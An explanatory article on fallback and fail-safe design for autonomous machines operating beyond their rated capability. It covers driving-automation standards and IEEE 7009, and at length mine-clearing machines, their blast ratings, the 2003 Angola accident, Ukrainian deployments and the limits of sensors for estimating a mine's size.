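# Fallback and fail-safe design for autonomous agents in situations beyond their rated capability

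## Ratings, fallbacks and safe states

A mine-clearing robot sets off buried mines as it works, so its makers build it to survive blasts up to a certain size. Armour designed for anti-personnel mines, which carry a small charge to injure a person, may not withstand an anti-tank mine, which carries several kilograms of explosive to stop a vehicle. The larger blast can cripple the robot in ground that nobody can safely enter.

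Every autonomous machine has some limit of this kind. Fallback and fail-safe design covers how a machine can detect that it is near or past its limit, what it should do then, and how sensing can keep it from reaching that limit. The vocabulary comes from several industries, but an ordinary lift illustrates most of it.

A machine's *rated capability*, or rating, is the range of conditions and loads that its makers designed and tested it to handle. If the plate in a lift reads "8 persons, 630 kg", the lift may well carry 700 kg, but its makers do not vouch for that load. A machine used beyond its rating will not necessarily fail, though there is much less evidence about what it will do.

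The sensor that weighs passengers under an elevator's floor is a *monitor*, a component that checks the machine and its surroundings and signals when a limit is near or passed. A monitor can make two kinds of error. It is a *miss* if the buzzer stays silent when the car is overloaded, and a *false alarm* if it sounds when the car is half empty. Setting the sensor to buzz at a lower weight gives fewer misses but more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how much harm each error does. Frequent false alarms do further harm because people learn to ignore the buzzer.

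When the buzzer sounds, the lift keeps its doors open and does not move. This is its *fallback*, the procedure that replaces normal operation once the machine can no longer continue safely. Standing at a floor with the doors open is a *safe state*, a condition in which the machine can remain without causing further harm. How long it can remain there also matters. Being stuck between floors for ten minutes is harmless, but a longer wait could harm a passenger who needs medicine that evening.

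A lift's brake is *fail-safe* because springs press it shut and an electric current holds it open, so a power cut stops the car. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a failure, perhaps at a reduced level, as a twin-engined airliner does when it flies to an airport on one engine. The choice between them depends largely on whether the system can reach a safe state when something breaks. A lift can stop anywhere in its shaft, but an airliner has to keep flying until it can land. Some aircraft therefore use *run-time assurance*, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one just before the aircraft would become unsafe.

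A *handover* passes control, or a single decision, from the machine to a person or another controller. For example, a self-service till hands over a decision when it stops at a bottle of wine and calls an assistant to check the customer's age.

### The wording for road vehicles

The most detailed definitions come from automated driving. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the "levels" of driving automation, defines an *operational design domain* (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function. One of its examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

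The boundary of an ODD can be imprecise. J3016 describes a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. Where the lines are worn for a short stretch, the system can use a digital map or follow the vehicle ahead. It asks the driver to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer. The driving system itself determines when changed conditions require the fallback, so the monitor is often part of the system whose limits it checks.

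In J3016, a fallback is triggered by a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably or by an exit from the ODD. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, takes the same two triggers from the international vocabulary ISO/TS 14812. A person who performs the fallback may keep driving or stop the car somewhere suitable, but an automated system must reach a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 calls "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. An example is a car parked on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. The signalling, lane changes and braking that bring it there make up the *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

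A Level 3 system drives itself but relies on a person who is ready to step in, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking for help. A Level 4 system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without a person's help.

Under J3016, a car that stops in a live traffic lane can count as having reached a minimal risk condition, since the outcome may vary with the failure and the surroundings. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), finds this too loose and proposes two terms. The *attainable* condition is the best that the driving system can reach given its faults. The *expected* condition is what a working system ought to reach in that vehicle on that road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, stopping in the lane can be both the attainable and the expected condition,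 because no driving system could do better. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors and the car cannot detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best it can attain. The expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, and Smith counts the shortfall as a failure of the driving system.

Smith mainly argues that the present definition is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a system can do at the time, every system always achieves it, and a car that can only brake in its lane would qualify as Level 4. He concedes that his version requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which is hard to draw because a brake actuator, for example, could fall on either side. The argument also applies to other machines, since a damaged machine could never fail to reach a safe state defined as whatever it can still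 do.

Regulators have moved towards a more modest term. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists May 2026 proposals to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex to the draft United Nations rules. "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it was. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. They are now UN Regulation No. 185.

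### Three ways of passing a limit

A hazard can exceed what a machine can withstand, even when the place and task are exactly those its makers had in mind. For example, a van may hit a pothole deep enough to break its axle, or a mine-clearing robot may set off an anti-tank mine too powerful for it. Harm follows almost immediately once the limit is passed, so protection has to come beforehand, from extra strength or from sensing the hazard at a distance.

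An autonomous machine may encounter conditions its makers did not design it for, as when a self-driving car enters thick fog. The machine is intact and can usually still slow down, stop or turn back, but its reading of the scene is now doubtful, including its ability to tell whether something is wrong. For systems that learn from examples, engineers call such input *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data used in training.

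The machine itself may also be damaged or worn. A car that has lost a headlight has a smaller rating than it had before, even if the road conditions are the same. The fallback may need the part that broke. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition. Without the backup, the vehicle could not carry out even a well-written fallback procedure.

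*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Pullum and colleagues, 2021) lists similar causes of failure: natural environmental stresses, the system's inadequate models of its environment, and component wear. The second cause is only a loose match, since a system can have a poor model of ordinary surroundings.

Exceeding a limit in one way can also lead immediately to exceeding it in another. In the mine-clearing accident in Angola, too strong a blast caused damage within a fraction of a second. J3016 makes some provision for this with a "failure mitigation strategy", a vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. The function is separate from the driving system, so it can act when a failure or an outside event has incapacitated that system. It also acts when a Level 3 user does not respond to a request to take over.

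### Disturbances that defeat a prewritten response

Designers write most fallbacks in advance, programming a reaction to each fault they imagine. Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) point out in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* that these reactions leave out whatever the designers did not foresee. They sort disturbances using six yes-or-no questions, restated from Staley and Scheutz (2021): whether the disturbance is permanent, whether it affects the robot's work, and whether the robot can predict it, detect it, avoid it, or mitigate its effects.

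Six such questions have 64 possible combinations of answers. The first two rows below are examples from Thierauf and Scheutz, and the other rows follow from the same logic.

| Disturbance | Example | What a prewritten response can do |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and avoidable | A thunderstorm on a drone's route | Plan a way round it |
| Unpredictable, undetectable, unavoidable and unmitigable, but transient | An underwater robot loses contact with its ship | Wait, or keep moving until contact returns |
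| Detectable but unpredictable | A fault that no designer imagined | Trigger a general reaction such as stopping, which helps only where stopping is safe |
| Lasting, harmful and undetectable | A sensor drifts while its readings stay plausible | Nothing, because no signal starts it |
| Detectable, but unavoidable and unmitigable | A small drone loses all power in flight | Perhaps warn people below; it cannot save the drone |

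The fourth row is the worst for a designer, because even a good fallback doesn't help if nothing triggers it. Only measures that are always active help there, such as thicker armour or a lower normal speed.

The scheme's weakness is that it does not account for *when* a disturbance becomes detectable. A robot that loses contact with its ship can presumably notice that messages have stopped, so "undetectable" in that example has to mean undetectable in advance. The mine-clearing robot's designers know that large mines exist, and its sensors will certainly register the explosion, but neither fact helps unless the robot can tell the size of the charge before touching it.

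Thierauf and Scheutz add a classification that links a failure's cause (hardware, software, environment or human error) to the conditions in which it occurs and to its effect. A failure may abort the mission, make the robot deviate from its intended behaviour, or wear the system down without visibly changing its behaviour. They based the classification on reports on *Sentry*, a deep-sea research robot whose dives typically last 12 to 24 hours. On its 510th dive, uneven drag from an externally mounted methane sensor made the vehicle hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. *Sentry* finished its survey levels, but its tracks wandered. The sensor had reduced the vehicle's rating. People worked out the new limit afterwards, and the operators kept the following surveys at or below that speed.

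Of 445 dives, 253 went entirely to plan, 168 deviated but completed the mission, and 24 ended in an abort. A failure event therefore occurred on 43% of dives, while about 95% met their main scientific goals. Two language models sorted the reports. They agreed on 68% of the detailed classifications, and the researchers settled the rest by hand.

The figures support the view that problems are routine and disasters are rare, at least for a mature robot with an experienced crew. They are less useful for judging fallbacks. A "failure event" is any departure from the plan, including a change made before launch because of bad weather. An aborted dive counts as a failed mission even where aborting was the right fallback and brought the robot home. Thierauf and Scheutz also credit the safe outcomes to "on-board autonomy or operator intervention" together, so the totals do not show how often *Sentry*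 recovered without operator help.

### A standard for failing safely

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, published standard 7009-2024 to set common ground across industries on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The standard is meant to give developers, users and regulators "a practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms (IEEE, 2024).

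The 2017 project authorisation for IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* included in its scope methods to test how safely a system fails and to certify the result "on a scale from weak to strong", with advice on improving systems that did badly. Such a scale would have let a buyer or a regulator compare two machines. The scope in IEEE's record of the published standard (2024) omits that clause but keeps the sentences around it. Grading is therefore no longer part of the stated scope, though the detailed text may still contain some form of rating. The StandICT catalogue's entry for the standard still includes the weak-to-strong scale as though it were part of the document.

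The 2017 authorisation also focuses on the danger of systems that keep operating after a malfunction, and calls for clear criteria to "terminate unsuccessful or compromised operations". Ending the operation suits a machine that can safely stop where it is, but may itself be dangerous for an aircraft or a car in a live lane.

The drafting took about five years longer than planned, with publication in July 2024. The working group kept a list of published literature, the "evidence base", against which members could review drafts. According to *Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base* by Ken Wallace, who chairs the group, the group searched a larger collection of literature for terms such as "anomaly", "detect", "fail-safe", "recover" and "tolerable", then reviewed each result before adding it. The first formal version, in December 2022, held 263 sources. The public version holds 505, including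 365 systematic syntheses of other research, 70 individual empirical studies and 44 standards. The rest are summaries and operational material.

The total combines the list of sources for the standard with a second list for a planned extension, and Wallace warns that a source's presence does not show that it influenced the text. The evidence base shows which sources the drafters had available, but does not trace any requirement to a finding. The extension, which IEEE authorised in November 2024, shifts the focus from design to operation. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024) will cover interventions when a system already in use behaves anomalously.

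### Four questions for every case

No agreed scale covers mine-clearing robots, robotaxis and software agents, so the practical way to compare them is to ask the same four questions about each.

What was the rating? Sometimes the makers have published a figure, and sometimes the limit becomes clear only after an accident.

Assessing what the agent could sense means asking whether any monitor could have detected the limit, and if so, whether early enough to matter.

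What did the fallback do? It may have reached a safe state, or stopped the machine somewhere dangerous, or never started.

In an example from J3016, a driverless car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car's monitor had raised a false alarm and its fallback had worked, but the trip continued only because a person was available to help.

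## Mine-clearing machines that strike a charge larger than they were built for

A mine-clearing machine works by striking mines that can wreck it. The two common types are the *flail* and the *tiller*. A flail spins a shaft hung with chains, which have hammers on their ends that beat the soil. 24 Kanal's *Украинский робот-разминировщик Змей кардинально обновили* (2026) compares the Zmiy, a Ukrainian flail robot, to a combine harvester with chains and hammers in place of the blades. Its hammers reach up to 18 cm into the ground. A tiller turns a toothed drum that cuts and churns the soil. Flails work better on surface mines and tillers on buried ones, according to Petrov's *BSDA 2026* (2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes. The Croatian firm DOK-ING mounts both tools on its 22-tonne MV-10.

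A flail or tiller may set a mine off, break it up or leave it live. A flail can throw a mine aside, and a tiller can push one deeper into soft ground. *Mechanical Demining* (HMA Global SOPs, 2018), by the demining specialist Andy Smith, describes these limits. The most dangerous miss for the machine is an anti-tank mine buried below the tool's reach. The tool loosens the soil above the mine, so the tracks are more likely to set it off as the machine moves forward.

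Most of these machines have little autonomy. A person steers from a distance, watching directly or through cameras. Before work starts, a team assesses the threat, including how large the mines may be, from maps, old defensive positions, past accidents and anything it has already found nearby. It then sends in a machine rated for the mines it expects, and may not learn that the assessment was wrong until a mine explodes.

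The assessment also determines how close the operator may stand to the machine. Smith's procedures require an operator without an armoured shield to stay at least 25 metres away where the team expects anti-personnel mines, and 50 metres away where it expects anti-tank mines. A team that overlooks anti-tank mines therefore endangers its operator as well as its machine.

A few machines still carry their operator. Euromaidan Press' *40-tonne machine and fleet of robots* describes the Swedish-built ScanJack 3500, which weighs nearly 40 tonnes and has an armoured cab for its driver. Smith sees little point in this, because the cab is often at the back, behind a heavy shield, and the driver cannot see the tool. Once the tool raises dust, the driver may see nothing at all and has to follow directions by radio. The machine is then in effect remote-controlled, and the driver's armour is wasted weight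 and money.

### How a machine gets its rating

The common reference for testing is *Test and evaluation of demining machines* (CWA 15044, 2009), published by CEN, the European standards body. The document is an agreement between manufacturers, testers and demining organisations and does not have the status of a European standard. It separates *performance*, how well the machine deals with mines, from *survivability*, how well it withstands their explosions.

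Testers assess survivability with charges of fixed size. The anti-personnel charge is 240 grams of TNT, and the anti-tank charge is 8 kg of TNT in a thin steel case, about 33 times as much. Testers set off the smallest charge first, under the centre of the tool, and depending on the result they may set off an equal one at the tool's end. Every machine must be tested with at least the anti-personnel charge. Whether it is also tested with the larger one depends mainly on what its maker says it can withstand.

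A machine's blast rating depends as much on where the charge goes off as on its weight in kilograms. CEN bases its standard test on a mine going off under the tool, which sits out in front of the machine. The same charge under a track or the hull can do far more damage. CEN therefore calls a statement that a machine survived a 10 kg blast "of no value" unless the report gives the location of the blast. The report should also describe the damage, since "survived" can mean that the machine needed no repair or merely that it was not a total loss.

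The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) sorts threats into *mine threat levels* (MTL), which help a buyer decide how much protection a machine needs.

| Level | Threat | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-01 | Anti-personnel mine that works by blast | PMN, PMD-6 |
| MTL-02 | Anti-personnel mine that throws fragments; small unexploded munitions | PROM-1, hand grenades |
| MTL-03 | Anti-vehicle mine that works by blast (03A under a wheel, 03B under the hull) | TM-46, TM-57 |
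| MTL-04 | Medium unexploded munitions | Mortar rounds, artillery shells up to 155 mm |
| MTL-05 | Anti-vehicle mine with a hollow charge, which drives a jet of metal through armour | AT-4 |
| MTL-06 | Anti-vehicle mine that forms a metal slug and fires it upwards | TMRP-6 |
| MTL-07 | Heavy unexploded munitions | Aircraft bombs of 250–500 kg |

The levels do not form a scale of explosive weight, since MTL-03A and MTL-03B cover the same mines in different positions, and MTL-05 and MTL-06 describe ways of piercing armour. MTL-03 also covers a wide range of charges. Someone laying an anti-tank mine can stack a second one on it or pack extra explosive underneath, for a total charge that GICHD puts at 15 to 20 kg. The result is still a blast mine, but its charge is roughly two to two and a half times the 8 kg used in the CEN test. A machine that has passed that test is therefore rated for an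 ordinary anti-tank mine, but not for everything in MTL-03.

GICHD does not list anti-personnel blast mines among the serious hazards to demining machines. However, Smith's procedures include a photograph of steel tracks so badly damaged by PMN-2 anti-personnel blast mines that the machine was not worth repairing. GICHD and Smith may both be right if GICHD means purpose-built machines, because Smith is discussing machines converted from civilian use. He asks for a trial with real mines in local soil before a machine first works in a region. If a machine designed to detonate mines suffers significant damage in the trial, the organisation should reject it.

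### Three blasts under one machine

In May 2014 the Swedish army's demining centre, SWEDEC, tested the Digger D-250, a remote-controlled tracked machine of about 12 tonnes, with a tiller fitted. *CWA 15044 Test and Evaluation of Digger D-250* (Lönnefelt and Larsson, 2014) reports both halves of the CEN procedure. SWEDEC planned and ran almost all of the test, which the manufacturer had requested and partly paid for.

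For the performance half of the test, the testers buried 450 dummy anti-personnel mines with live detonators in lanes of sand, gravel and topsoil, at three depths. The tiller triggered 375 and disabled another 66 by breaking them up, so it cleared 98% and left 9 live. Of the 50 mines at the surface of the topsoil lane, it triggered only 11, although it disabled 38 more. Lönnefelt and Larsson think the teeth often caught a mine on its edge and turned it over without pressing the detonator. Six of the nine live mines were in sand, which holds a mine less firmly.

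Each combination of soil and depth had only 50 targets, so the results are fairly uncertain. In CEN's example, a machine that clears 45 of 50 could have a true rate between 78% and 97%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, a machine that clears all 50 could have a true rate as low as about 93%.

For the survivability half of the test, the manufacturer asked for two 5 kg mines as well as the required 8 kg charge. The operator steered from a safe house, and the tiller set off all three.

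| Blast | Tiller shaft | Damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | One layer of 12 mm steel, designed for anti-personnel mines | Shaft bent beyond repair | About 4 hours, with a new shaft |
| 5 kg | Two layers of 12 mm steel | One tooth support broken off, two teeth loose, small oil leak | 2 hours |
| 8 kg | The same two-layer shaft | More damage to the tiller, larger oil leak | 4 hours |

After the 8 kg blast, the operator drove the machine off the site. The oil leak came from a connector that the shock had loosened, and tightening it stopped the leak.

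The D-250 had two ratings, depending on the tool. A crew that knew only the model's name could send it against anti-tank mines with the wrong shaft. After the first blast, continuing with the bent shaft would have damaged the belt drive, but the machine might have seemed fit to carry on because the tool's frame was intact.

The trial did not include a blast under the tracks, and the 98% figure does not show how often one would happen. The dummy mines copied small anti-personnel mines, and a tiller may do better or worse against large ones. If it missed anti-tank mines at the same 2% rate, it would leave an average of one live mine in a field containing fifty. Smith suggests working the soil to 30 cm where anti-tank mines may be present, to make a blast under the tracks less likely, but the D-250 can dig no deeper than 25 cm and the Zmiy's hammers reach 18 cm.

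Smith would avoid this class of machine. He argues that makers' claims of "repairable damage" mean little when the repair costs more than a replacement, and that a mine under the tracks will always be catastrophic. A small machine may be thrown into the air and crushed by its own weight on landing. He prefers a light remote-controlled machine that is protected only against anti-personnel mines and kept away from anything bigger.

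The Swedish repair times weaken the point about cost, at least for mines that the tool catches, but not the point about tracks. Smith's alternative also relies more heavily on the threat assessment. If the assessors overlook an anti-tank mine, a machine with a strong tool may need only a few hours of repairs, while a light one will probably be beyond repair.

### The accident in Angola

On 30 October 2003 a demining team in Angola was working around a wrecked T55 tank. An anti-tank mine had exploded beneath the tank while it was pushing mine rollers, breaching the hull and killing people. The team brought up a Mine Clearing Cultivator, a 32-ton remote-controlled machine that digs through soil with a front attachment. On its first pass along the tank's east side, another mine exploded as the attachment drew level with the turret.

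According to its description, the cultivator could survive blasts of 6 kg. The mine, listed as a Soviet TM-57, had already exploded, so its charge had to be inferred. The two candidate figures were 6.34 kg, about 6% over the rating, and 7.5 kg, 25% over.

The explosion happened in a confined space, which may help explain why an excess of only 6% caused severe damage. In open ground, much of a blast spreads away from the machine, but here the tank's steel hull stood on one side and would have reflected part of the pressure back. The cultivator probably took a harder blow than the same mine would have given it in an open field, though nobody could measure how much harder. The accident therefore shows that the 6 kg figure did not cover this position, but it is poor evidence that the figure was wrong.

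Independent evidence about the machine was also incomplete at the time. The US Army had begun testing the same type in Virginia that spring, but rain repeatedly interrupted the work in one of the wettest years on record. The test report, *Operational Evaluation Test of Mine Clearing Cultivator and Mine Clearing Sifter* (2005), came out more than a year after the accident.

The explosion cut off the operator's view through the machine's cameras. The cultivator stopped, but its engine kept running, and grass caught fire. A man climbed across to the machine and switched the engine off by hand, so the crew evidently had no working remote shutdown.

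Stopping did not make the machine fully safe. The situation can still get worse when a stationary machine has its engine running, may be leaking fuel or oil, and is close to burning grass, and this one stood on ground that had not been fully cleared. Remote control had still served its most important purpose, because nobody was inside the cultivator when it struck an anti-tank mine. The tank had struck one at almost the same spot, and that explosion was fatal.

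The investigator advised fitting a second control system that would survive the blast, on the same principle as a self-driving car's backup power supply. It would need its own aerial, wiring and battery, well away from the tool, or one explosion could destroy both systems.

A cheaper, fail-safe option is to make the engine cut out whenever the radio link drops. Nobody would then have had to board the cultivator, but each dropout would also strand a machine that could still drive, perhaps beside a fire. A second control system costs more but lets the operator choose between driving out and shutting down.

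### Withdrawing, recovering and leaving a machine to burn

The Angola team could not have followed Smith's procedures for what to do after a detonation, because they date from 2018 and their earliest version from 2007. They are still a useful standard for judging the accident because they cover nearly every step of it.

The operator first withdraws the machine over the ground it has already processed. This is the best way out, but it isn't safe to walk on because the tool may have left live mines there. The machine goes to an inspection area near the edge of the site, where a deminer in protective clothing checks the tool for caught mines or pieces of mines. Mechanics look for damage only after this check. Meanwhile, the team leader marks the location of the explosion on a map.

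After an explosion, an undamaged machine can go back to work, generally at least five metres from where the explosion occurred. If the machine was damaged, the team leader must review the plan, and if further explosions may damage a machine, it must stay out of that area. A machine must also stop work when it finds or sets off an "unexpectedly large hazard", until the team leader and the site supervisor have decided whether it should continue.

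That last rule partly makes up for the machine's inability to sense the first large mine before it explodes. The explosion is strong evidence that there are more nearby, because people often lay mines in patterns. One anti-tank mine also suggests that the threat assessment was wrong for the whole area.

If the tool rises and falls as the machine moves, it is no longer working at a constant depth and may be passing over deep mines. HMA Global SOPs treat this warning as a reason to withdraw at once. They also require the team to test the machine beforehand in safe ground with similar soil, measuring the depth in five places and taking the smallest figure as the machine's reliable depth. If that is too shallow to reach the anti-tank mines the team expects, the team keeps the machine out of the area, even if its tool could survive the blast.

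If the machine cannot move, all other work within 150 metres stops. A mine-protected vehicle, built to shield its occupants from a blast, may drive in and tow the machine out if the supervisor agrees. Otherwise deminers clear a path by hand. Where no recovery vehicle is available, the path must be at least two metres wide, with three metres of cleared ground on every side of the machine, so that a mechanic can reach it. The supervisor must approve a written recovery plan before the machine starts work.

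If the machine is on fire, the remote operator tries to drive it to a place where people can safely fight the fire. If that fails, the operator shuts down the engine. The crew of a mine-protected vehicle may pull alongside and use extinguishers from inside, but they must not get out. Nobody may enter uncleared ground to put out the fire because, as Smith writes, "A burning machine is not as important as an employee."

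By these rules, the Angola team made its first mistake before the explosion. The wrecked tank had already shown that the area contained anti-tank mines, and Smith does not permit deliberately using machines where large mines are known to be present. The cultivator was also working right beside the site of an earlier explosion, well inside the five-metre limit. Under the rules, deminers would have had to clear the ground around the tank by hand.

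Clearing by hand is also dangerous. An anti-tank mine normally needs the weight of a vehicle to set it off, but some have booby traps that a much lighter load can trigger. Ukraine's State Emergency Service warned of these traps in a statement quoted in Shramko's *Armtrac 400 demining vehicle hits a powerful mine in Kharkiv region*. A team might reasonably prefer to risk an empty machine. Smith counters that skilled searchers can look for such traps, whereas a machine may scatter mines or leave them damaged and more sensitive for the people who follow.

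The procedures would have helped the team less once the mine had exploded. The cultivator could not withdraw, and the next step, shutting down the engine remotely, needs a control link that still works after the blast. Smith assumes that the link has survived, and the investigator's proposal would fill that gap. CEN has a similar gap. It recommends testing the recovery of a disabled machine and lists three situations: stuck but still working, stuck without power, and without power but not stuck. A machine whose engine runs but which no longer responds to its operator would fall under "other scenarios".

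The man who switched off the engine climbed across to the machine, which presumably kept him off uncleared soil. Smith allows something similar when an operator has to be rescued from a burning machine, since the operator may step straight into a vehicle alongside, but he makes no such exception for an empty machine. The man in Angola boarded a damaged machine that was still running at the scene of a fire, and this mostly benefited equipment.

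### Damage and autonomy in Ukraine

Ukraine has become the main source of recent experience. Its fleet had grown to 305 demining machines by 1 May 2026, according to Odessa Journal (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *European demining machine makers boost shipments to Ukraine* (2026) reported that 135 of the demining machines working there in January came from two makers, DOK-ING and the Swiss-based GCS.

The most favourable figures come from DOK-ING. Its demining specialist Krešimir Marjanović, who trained operators in Ukraine, told Petrov that all 69 MV-10s sent there were still operational in May 2026. They had also survived nearby explosions of TM-62 mines, which are designed to destroy battle tanks. The record is impressive if it is complete, but "operational" includes machines that have been repaired, and Marjanović did not say how many had been damaged by mines. "Nearby" is also the kind of description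 that CEN warns against. A TM-62 that explodes under the flail tests a machine very differently from one that explodes under a track.

Reports of single explosions describe damage to the tool. Ukrinform's *Mine clearance vehicle damaged after driving over anti-tank mine near Izium* describes a mine that damaged the rotor of a GCS-200 without hurting anyone. In Shramko's report, a powerful anti-vehicle mine blew up the working tool of an Armtrac 400. Both fit the Swedish results, in which the tool took most of the damage. Neither report gives the size of the charge or records whether the machine returned to work, so they cannot show how often a mine destroys a machine outright.

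Reconnaissance drones tracked one MV-10 as it worked in a field, and a Russian Lancet attack drone then hit it. Ukraine's State Special Transport Service had used the machine, nicknamed Nadiia ("Hope"), since February 2024 to clear about 91 hectares and more than 1,350 explosive items. According to *Demining machine hit by a Lancet drone was restored* (2025), the strike damaged the hull, wiring, hydraulics and fire-extinguishing equipment. DOK-ING's business development director said the machine was not designed for such an attack. The operators were at a distance and unhurt, and a Ukrainian firm repaired the machine in 20 days. Mine threat levels do not cover drones, and a threat assessment limited to the ground would miss them.

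Ukrainian operators still steer demining machines themselves, but distance has protected them. The Straits Times' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* describes an operator for the HALO Trust, a demining charity, working north of Kyiv. He or she sits in a steel cage a few metres from an unmanned excavator and guides it with a joystick and virtual-reality glasses. The MV-10's remote control reaches 1.5 km. Some safety rules require remote operation, although operators say it can be slower than driving from inside, according to Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate*. Jamming by both armies has also disrupted survey drones, and HALO has lost several of them.

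Military units are also beginning to use robots to clear mines under fire. Ukrinform's *Third Army Corps uses ground robots for mine clearance and assault support* (September 2026) reported the first Ukrainian use of ground robots to clear mines in an offensive. An army can accept more losses than a charity because it needs only a reasonably safe path and can leave some mines behind.

Other ground robots can already drive much further without help. *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (UA.News, 2026) reported that a Ukrainian unit sent one nearly 20 km without operator intervention in late 2026. Soldiers first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot followed the route using cameras and other sensors. The unit wanted a robot that could keep going if communications failed and leave its operators free to watch for mines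 and drones.

The same ability would suit a demining machine, although the robot was not one. Smith's fallback sends a machine back over ground it has just processed, so it would already have a record of the route. If the radio link failed, the machine could retreat by itself, provided its tracks, steering and navigation sensors still worked after the blast. In Angola the damage was probably too great for that. Autonomous retreat would help more often after a smaller explosion or when jamming cut the link.

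Automatic retreat would not help a machine recognise an oversized mine before striking it. In Ukraine, AI is being applied earlier, during the survey, where HALO is training systems to find mines and other explosives in drone photographs, with an accuracy of about 70% so far. That figure does not separate misses from false alarms, and cameras are of little use for finding fully buried mines. Unless another sensor can estimate the size of the charge before the tool reaches it, the operator still relies on a judgement people made before the machine set out.

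## Deciding what to do when a robot finds a mine but cannot tell its size

A mine-clearing robot with a sensor ahead of its tool may detect a mine before striking it but be unable to tell whether it is a small anti-personnel mine or a large one that exceeds the robot's rating, like the mine in Angola. The robot can drive on, take another reading, or stop and call for help. The best choice depends on how likely the mine is to be large and how serious each mistake would be.

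### What sensors reveal about size

No common mine sensor measures the weight of explosive. Designers have to infer it from features that tend to accompany a large charge, such as a lot of metal or a wide case.

A metal detector produces a changing magnetic field, which makes currents flow in nearby metal, and detects the field those currents produce. Signal strength is a poor guide to size because it depends so heavily on depth. According to the standards body ASTM, the response can fall with the sixth power of depth, so doubling the depth can make the signal 64 times weaker. A scrap of metal near the surface can therefore give the same signal as a much larger object further down.

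The phase of the signal (its timing relative to the detector's own field) is more useful. *A Multidisciplinary Analysis of Frequency Domain Metal Detectors for Humanitarian Demining* (Bruschini, 2002) found that phase can separate large metal objects from small debris, but that it worked only to a limited extent for mines with a moderate amount of metal, such as the PMN. Telling one mine from another also required knowing which types were likely in the area.

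Ground-penetrating radar sends radio waves into the soil and records reflections where the material changes, so it can detect plastic as well as metal. *Modern GPR Target Recognition Methods* (2022) describes typical mine radars that resolve objects 5–10 cm wide at depths of about 15–30 cm. Anti-tank mines are several times as wide as most anti-personnel mines, so a clean image should be enough to tell them apart. However, plastic reflects radar weakly, and the much stronger reflection from the ground surface is a major source of false alarms, as *Ground tracking for improved landmine detection in a GPR system* (2025) explains. Software must filter out that reflection and the soil clutter before looking for the curved trace of a buried object. This makes automatic recognition particularly hard on a moving platform, according to *Model-Based GPR Landmine Detection Using Full-Wave Inversion*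 (Lambot, Freixo Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026).

Some detectors combine the two methods, including ALIS, which Motoyuki Sato describes in FastTIMES's *Landmines* (2025). The operator finds a metal object, then passes the radar over an area of about 50 by 50 cm for roughly 30 seconds. A smartphone shows horizontal slices of the ground, and the operator reads the object's size and depth from them. A robot could pause and make the same scan, but it would need software to interpret the images.

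Even a perfect outline of a mine would leave some doubt about how much explosive it holds. *Research on the problem of landmines and explosive remnants of war worldwide* (Ćosić and Ćatović, 2024) reports that anti-tank blast mines hold between 4 and 11 kg, so a robot rated for 6 kg would survive some and not others. People rarely stack anti-tank mines, but a downward-looking radar would probably show much the same outline for two stacked mines as for one.

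### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best recent results on size come from an advanced metal detector called APEX, which compares each signal with a library of known objects. It reports the object's depth, the closest match and a confidence score. *Field testing and evaluation* (Kryvova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 45 days of trials at five sites in Ukraine. Compared with an ordinary detector, APEX rejected 80–85% of the harmless clutter at three sites where the targets were smaller munitions. In a field of TM-62M anti-tank mines, which have metal cases, it rejected 98%.

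APEX cannot detect the TM-62P3, a version of the same anti-tank mine with very little metal. A robot that relied on APEX could therefore recognise one large mine very reliably but miss another of the same family. The survey data must also be processed afterwards to produce a list of places to dig, so at present APEX is better suited to a survey before the robot sets out than to a last-moment decision. The developers plan to tow a wider version behind a remote-controlled machine.

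Researchers made a broader comparison on a test field in Oklahoma, which Baur, in *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, stocked with 143 types of ordnance. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) gives these detection rates:

| Sensor | Targets | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld metal detector or magnetometer | Iron and steel items, buried | Over 95% |
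| Handheld metal detector or magnetometer | Plastic items, buried | Under 10% |
| Radar on a cart | Plastic items, buried | 55.6% |
| Radar on a drone | Plastic items, buried | 18.2% |
| Ordinary colour camera on a drone | Items on the surface | 94.8% |

Finding an object is also easier than identifying it. The cameras could uniquely identify 45.4% of the surface targets. In their summary of the Oklahoma work, Kryvova and colleagues say that radar, metal detection and magnetometry could show only "anomalies". The 55.6% for cart radar is thus the rate at which it detected objects, and its rate for judging their size would presumably be lower.

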